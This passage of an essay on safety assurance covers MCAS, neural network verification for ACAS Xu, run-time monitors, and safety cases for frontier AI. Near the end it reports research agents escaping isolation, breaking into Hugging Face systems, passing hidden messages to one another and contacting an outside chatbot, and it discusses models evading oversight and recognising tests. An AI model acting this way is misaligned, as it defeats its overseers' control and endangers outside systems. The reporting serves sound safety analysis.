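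As far as the investigators could tell, MCAS met its requirements. A test that fed it a high reading and checked that the stabiliser moved would have passed, and a proof that it always responds this way would have succeeded. In Rushby's terms, the software could be correct without being perfect. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to "faulty implementation of software requirements" since 1992. The deaths in the MAX crashes don't fall into that category, because the fault was in the requirements.

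A more realistic simulator test might have exposed the problem, because passing would have depended on whether ordinary pilots could save the aircraft, not on whether the software met its specification. But someone would have had to doubt the assumption about pilots before thinking to run such a test.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they show a high angle. It also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In its 2024 guidance, which follows instructions Congress gave after the crashes, the FAA tells makers to check that pilots will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on pilots' mistakes. If a warning is clear and the workload isn't excessive, makers may assume that pilots will respond correctly.

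## Design-level assurance for learned systems: from ACAS Xu to AI agents

DO-178C assumes that engineers write software from requirements, so a reviewer can trace each line of code back to its purpose. A neural network's behaviour is determined by its weights, which are numbers that a training program, rather than a person, adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Researchers have most closely studied the effect of this on certification in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

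ACAS Xu takes as input the distance and direction of another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until the two are too close in height, and the system's previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time value, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

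Engineers had earlier tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, that many encounters without a collision would support a collision rate below about one in 500,000, if real encounters resemble the simulated ones. The networks also produce an output for every situation between the simulated ones.

### Weights without requirements

Each network has 300 nodes in six hidden layers of 50. A node multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The function that replaces negative totals with zero is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, so the 45 networks have about 600,000 in total.

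The program that runs the ACAS Xu networks is tiny, with a few loops and one decision, whether a total is negative. Engineers can trace this code to a requirement and even prove that it does the arithmetic correctly. A single encounter in which some totals are negative and others positive gives full branch coverage, and also full MC/DC because the decision has only one condition. But the tests would almost certainly reach the same coverage if all the weights were replaced with random numbers. Engineers also can't point to a requirement that explains why a particular weight is 0.37 rather than 0.41.

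Researchers have tried to define a better measure for networks. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, counts the share of nodes that the tests activate. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and others found that tests generated to raise this share detected fewer faults and had less natural inputs. That isn't very surprising, since a node's activation is weak evidence of whether the network's answer is right.

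### Every input in a region

Reluplex is a tool that proves properties of a network for a whole region of inputs. Katz and colleagues explain it with a network of two nodes. The first computes max(0, x), the second max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. (They describe the output as always identical to the input, but the equations in their example give the absolute value of x.)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The tool looks for a counterexample, an x in that range with an output above 1:

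- If only the first node is active, the output is x, which is at most 1.
- If only the second is active, the output is −x, which is also at most 1.
- If both or neither are active, x must be 0, and so is the output.

There is no counterexample, so the property holds for all the infinitely many real numbers in the range.

Within each case, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method can decide whether they have a solution. But a network with 300 nodes has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

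Reluplex avoids splitting most nodes into their active and inactive cases. It starts with values that may break the rule for some nodes and repairs them one at a time, splitting a node only after repairing it five times. It also calculates limits on each node's total, and if a total must be positive throughout the region, it rules out the inactive case. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the nodes, the limits determined which case applied to each of the others.

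They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks in each version |
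| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

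The proofs in the first row took more than four and a half days of computing. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. So the property was wrong rather than the networks, although deciding this after seeing the result is a little uncomfortable. The last row revealed a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

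Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, with safeguards that keep rounding errors small but don't guarantee a correct answer. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to alter images so that they fooled networks that verification tools had verified as safe from such changes. Bentley's proof of binary search had failed for much the same reason, because it treated the computer's numbers as ideal ones.

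Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. By 2022, the best tools in an annual competition could answer nearly all the ACAS Xu questions within the time limit of about two minutes each. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

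The questions that tools can answer about image networks are much narrower. A tool can prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph won't make the network miss the pedestrian in it, but not that the network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write down which of all possible pictures contain one. ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify because "near and approaching from the left" translates into ranges of five numbers.

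Proofs about language models are further behind. In 2024 Jason Gross and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small models that pick the largest of a few numbers. To do this, they first worked out how the models solve the task, which was feasible only because the models and the task were simple.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single decision, but ACAS Xu makes many during an encounter, and each one changes the aircraft's position and which network gives the next advisory. Alternating between left and right turns may be an unreasonable way to avoid an intruder even when either turn would be reasonable on its own. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advisories prevents collisions.

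Two of them, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, returned to the question in 2019. They divided the possible positions of the two aircraft into small cells. They used a verification tool to find every advisory the network could give in each cell, then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. If no chain of cells leads to a collision, the system is safe. They proved that some networks similar to those of ACAS Xu were safe, as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits. With looser limits, some encounters were potentially unsafe.

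Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) tried the original prototype, working backwards from collisions. Their title gives the result: *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They found encounters that end in a collision even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory at once and an intruder that flies straight. The networks had passed most of Reluplex's checks, and the checks were correct, but they were about the wrong thing. (These were research networks. The official standard for ACAS Xu, published in 2020, kept the tables.)

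### A monitor and a safe fallback

Engineers may not have to verify the network. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor checks the actions of a controller too complex to verify. If an action looks dangerous, the monitor hands control to a fallback controller that is also simple enough to verify. Lui Sha described this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

What the monitor checks matters a great deal. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second and needs 40 metres to stop. Its controller, a neural network, selects an action every tenth of a second, during which the car covers two metres. A fallen tree lies 41 metres ahead, and the network selects "keep going".

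A monitor that blocks only actions that would themselves cause a collision will approve this one, because the car will still be 39 metres from the tree. By then no action can prevent the crash. The monitor keeps approving actions until the tree is about a metre away, then brakes, and the car hits the tree at nearly full speed.

A better monitor checks whether the car could still stop *after* the action. At 39 metres it couldn't, so the monitor blocks the action and brakes at once, and the car stops a metre short.

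Call a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from there. Run-time assurance works under these conditions:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. The monitor approves an action only if every state that might result is also recoverable.
3. Otherwise the fallback takes over in time, and it works as designed.

Being in a recoverable state is then a loop invariant, like those in Dijkstra's remainder program. Each approved action preserves it, so the system stays safe for any number of steps, whatever the network outputs.

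The US Air Force uses this idea on the F-16 fighter. A computer continually predicts whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground by rolling upright and pulling up hard. When it is almost too late for that manoeuvre, the computer takes over and performs it. It waits that long because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

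In 2021 Mathieu Damour and others proposed a fallback for ACAS Xu too. The system would use the networks only where a tool had proved that they agree closely enough with the table, and would use the table in the remaining situations. Keeping part of the table gives up some of the memory savings.

The monitor can check "every state that might result" only if it has accurate sensors and a model of what other people may do. A model that allows for a child running out from behind any parked car will hardly let the car move, but if the model leaves out that possibility, the guarantee won't hold when a child does run out. The fallback can also be wrong for the situation, as it was when Cruise's car tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath.

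Stopping is the obvious fallback for an agent that works on a computer, but it isn't always safe. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new server. It switches off the backups to save time, moves half of the records, and then tries to delete a folder it shouldn't. A monitor blocks the deletion and stops the agent. The company's records are now split between two servers with no backups, so one broken disk could destroy half of them. The monitor should have intervened when the agent switched off the backups, even though that lost no data. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, leave no fallback.

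### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much more ambitious version of this approach for powerful AI systems. Clark Barrett, one of Reluplex's developers, is a co-author. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

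For ACAS Xu, the world model would be the equations for how aircraft move, and the specification would set a minimum distance between them. Bak and Tran's analysis had these parts, but the verifier found collisions instead of a proof.

The proof may also just limit the probability of harm. Suppose it shows that the probability is at most ε if the world model is right, and there is a probability δ that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall probability of harm is then at most about

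ε + δ.

If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the limit is about 1%, and more work on the proof won't improve it. Bishop and colleagues found the same with their reactor assessor, whose 1% of doubt outweighed everything else.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the harms people most fear from AI happen in a world too complicated to model with the necessary precision. Whether an email does harm, for example, depends on who reads it and what they do next. Mirto and colleagues list the same difficulty among the ways ordinary testing does not fit agents. Goals such as "act helpfully" or "escalate appropriately" are incomplete, depend on context and extend over time.

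Proponents, including Nora Ammann, another co-author, reply that the guarantee was always relative to a world model, which need not cover everything and can include measures of its own uncertainty. Developers can begin with limited tasks, such as running an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models and can specify which voltages are dangerous. A specification can also be strict enough to rule out many harmless actions, so that nobody has to define exactly which actions are harmful.

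This is convincing for the grid, but for a general agent much of the objection still stands, because a specification strict enough to exclude every harmful email would probably exclude most useful ones. Sifakis distinguishes constraints that a system must always respect from goals it must reach. The constraints are easier to specify, but an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing.

It may be better to verify what the AI produces than to verify the AI itself. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could trust Claude's proofs about xv6 without any guarantee about Claude, because a proof assistant checked them. The falling cost of proofs makes this approach much more practical than it was in 2024. But specifications are no easier to get right, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich's worthless theorem about power cuts showed, and the approach covers only products whose requirements somebody can state.

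### Safety cases and the new standards

When engineers can't fully prove that a system is safe, they can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

The argument divides a main claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence. A case for a neural version of ACAS Xu might claim that the sensors are accurate, that the advisories prevent collisions if the sensors are accurate, and that the aircraft follows the advisories. Tests could support the first claim, and a proof could support the second. Writing this down lets a reviewer see which claim has failed. For example, Reluplex's proofs would not have supported the second claim, because they concern single advisories.

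Standards for learned components rely heavily on arguments of this kind. UL 4600 (2020) requires a safety case for driverless cars. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, as in the Cruise crash. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train it.

Aviation has moved more slowly. EASA's guidance, first issued in 2021 and expanded in 2024, relies on "learning assurance", which partly replaces tracing code to requirements. Developers have to show that the training data represent the system's operating conditions, that they controlled the training process, and that the finished network performs well on data it hasn't seen. EASA followed this with a formal proposal in November 2025. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked on a joint process for machine learning since 2019, limited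 at first to networks that stop learning before they enter service. ASTM's F3269 covers run-time assurance for aircraft.

These documents specify what evidence to collect, but they don't solve the problem Rushby pointed out in DO-178C. None explains how much a given amount of evidence lowers the failure rate of a neural network.

### Safety cases for AI agents

AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continue. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected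 complexity.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out what its argument rests on at present. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, summarises the document. OpenAI relies on four layers: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. Their importance changes as the model moves towards release:

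| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Alignment, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Alignment, automatic classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI says that during research it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The case for safety at that stage therefore doesn't depend on the model behaving well. This is sensible, because tests can establish little about a model that may behave differently when it recognises them.

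Like several versions of one program, these layers protect much better than a single one only if they don't fail together. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents had found that they could write files to an internal service for software packages. They used that one service to get past two barriers, leaving messages for one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate, and reaching the internet from their isolated environment.

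The second escape shows why a fast stop isn't enough. On 20 September an agent used a mistake in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and detection of internet access stops the job automatically. These changes remove most of the delay if the monitor detects the access, but they can't take back a message the agent has already sent, so safety still depends on keeping the agent in a state where switching it off is enough.

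Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks more like a traditional safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, uses eight numbered claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. The rating in February was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

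The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains how the claims fit together. For each kind of misalignment, the report roughly multiplies its likelihood, the harm it would cause if nobody intervened, and the chance that the safeguards fail. Anthropic has already observed some misalignment, but considers its expected harm low. Severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour would be much worse, but Anthropic thinks it very unlikely, partly because nobody has seen any.

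That reasoning depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine Anthropic's oversight without detection. If they could, the absence of evidence would mean little, and several of the other estimates would be wrong at the same time. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three factors are each 10%, which gives a risk of one in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the first claim is false, and that each factor would then be 50%. The risk becomes

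0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.125 ≈ 0.0072,

about seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the first claim is false. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with models that recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good enough. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

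An argument from limited ability can be sound, but it gets weaker with each more capable model, and AI companies are trying to build those as fast as they can. By contrast, an argument about an aircraft's design stays valid until somebody changes the aircraft. The review was also light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

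METR has examined a different part of Anthropic's argument more closely, the risk from AI that automates research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, drew on much more private information. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. OpenAI has since let in assessors too, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first organisations to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Outside reviewers are valuable because a developer's safety case may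 leave out whatever the developer hasn't thought of.

Better evidence about the design would have to come from looking inside the model, as Dijkstra recommended for his multiplier. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent and how the network uses them. If they could reliably read a model's plans, they could check Anthropic's first claim directly instead of inferring it from behaviour.
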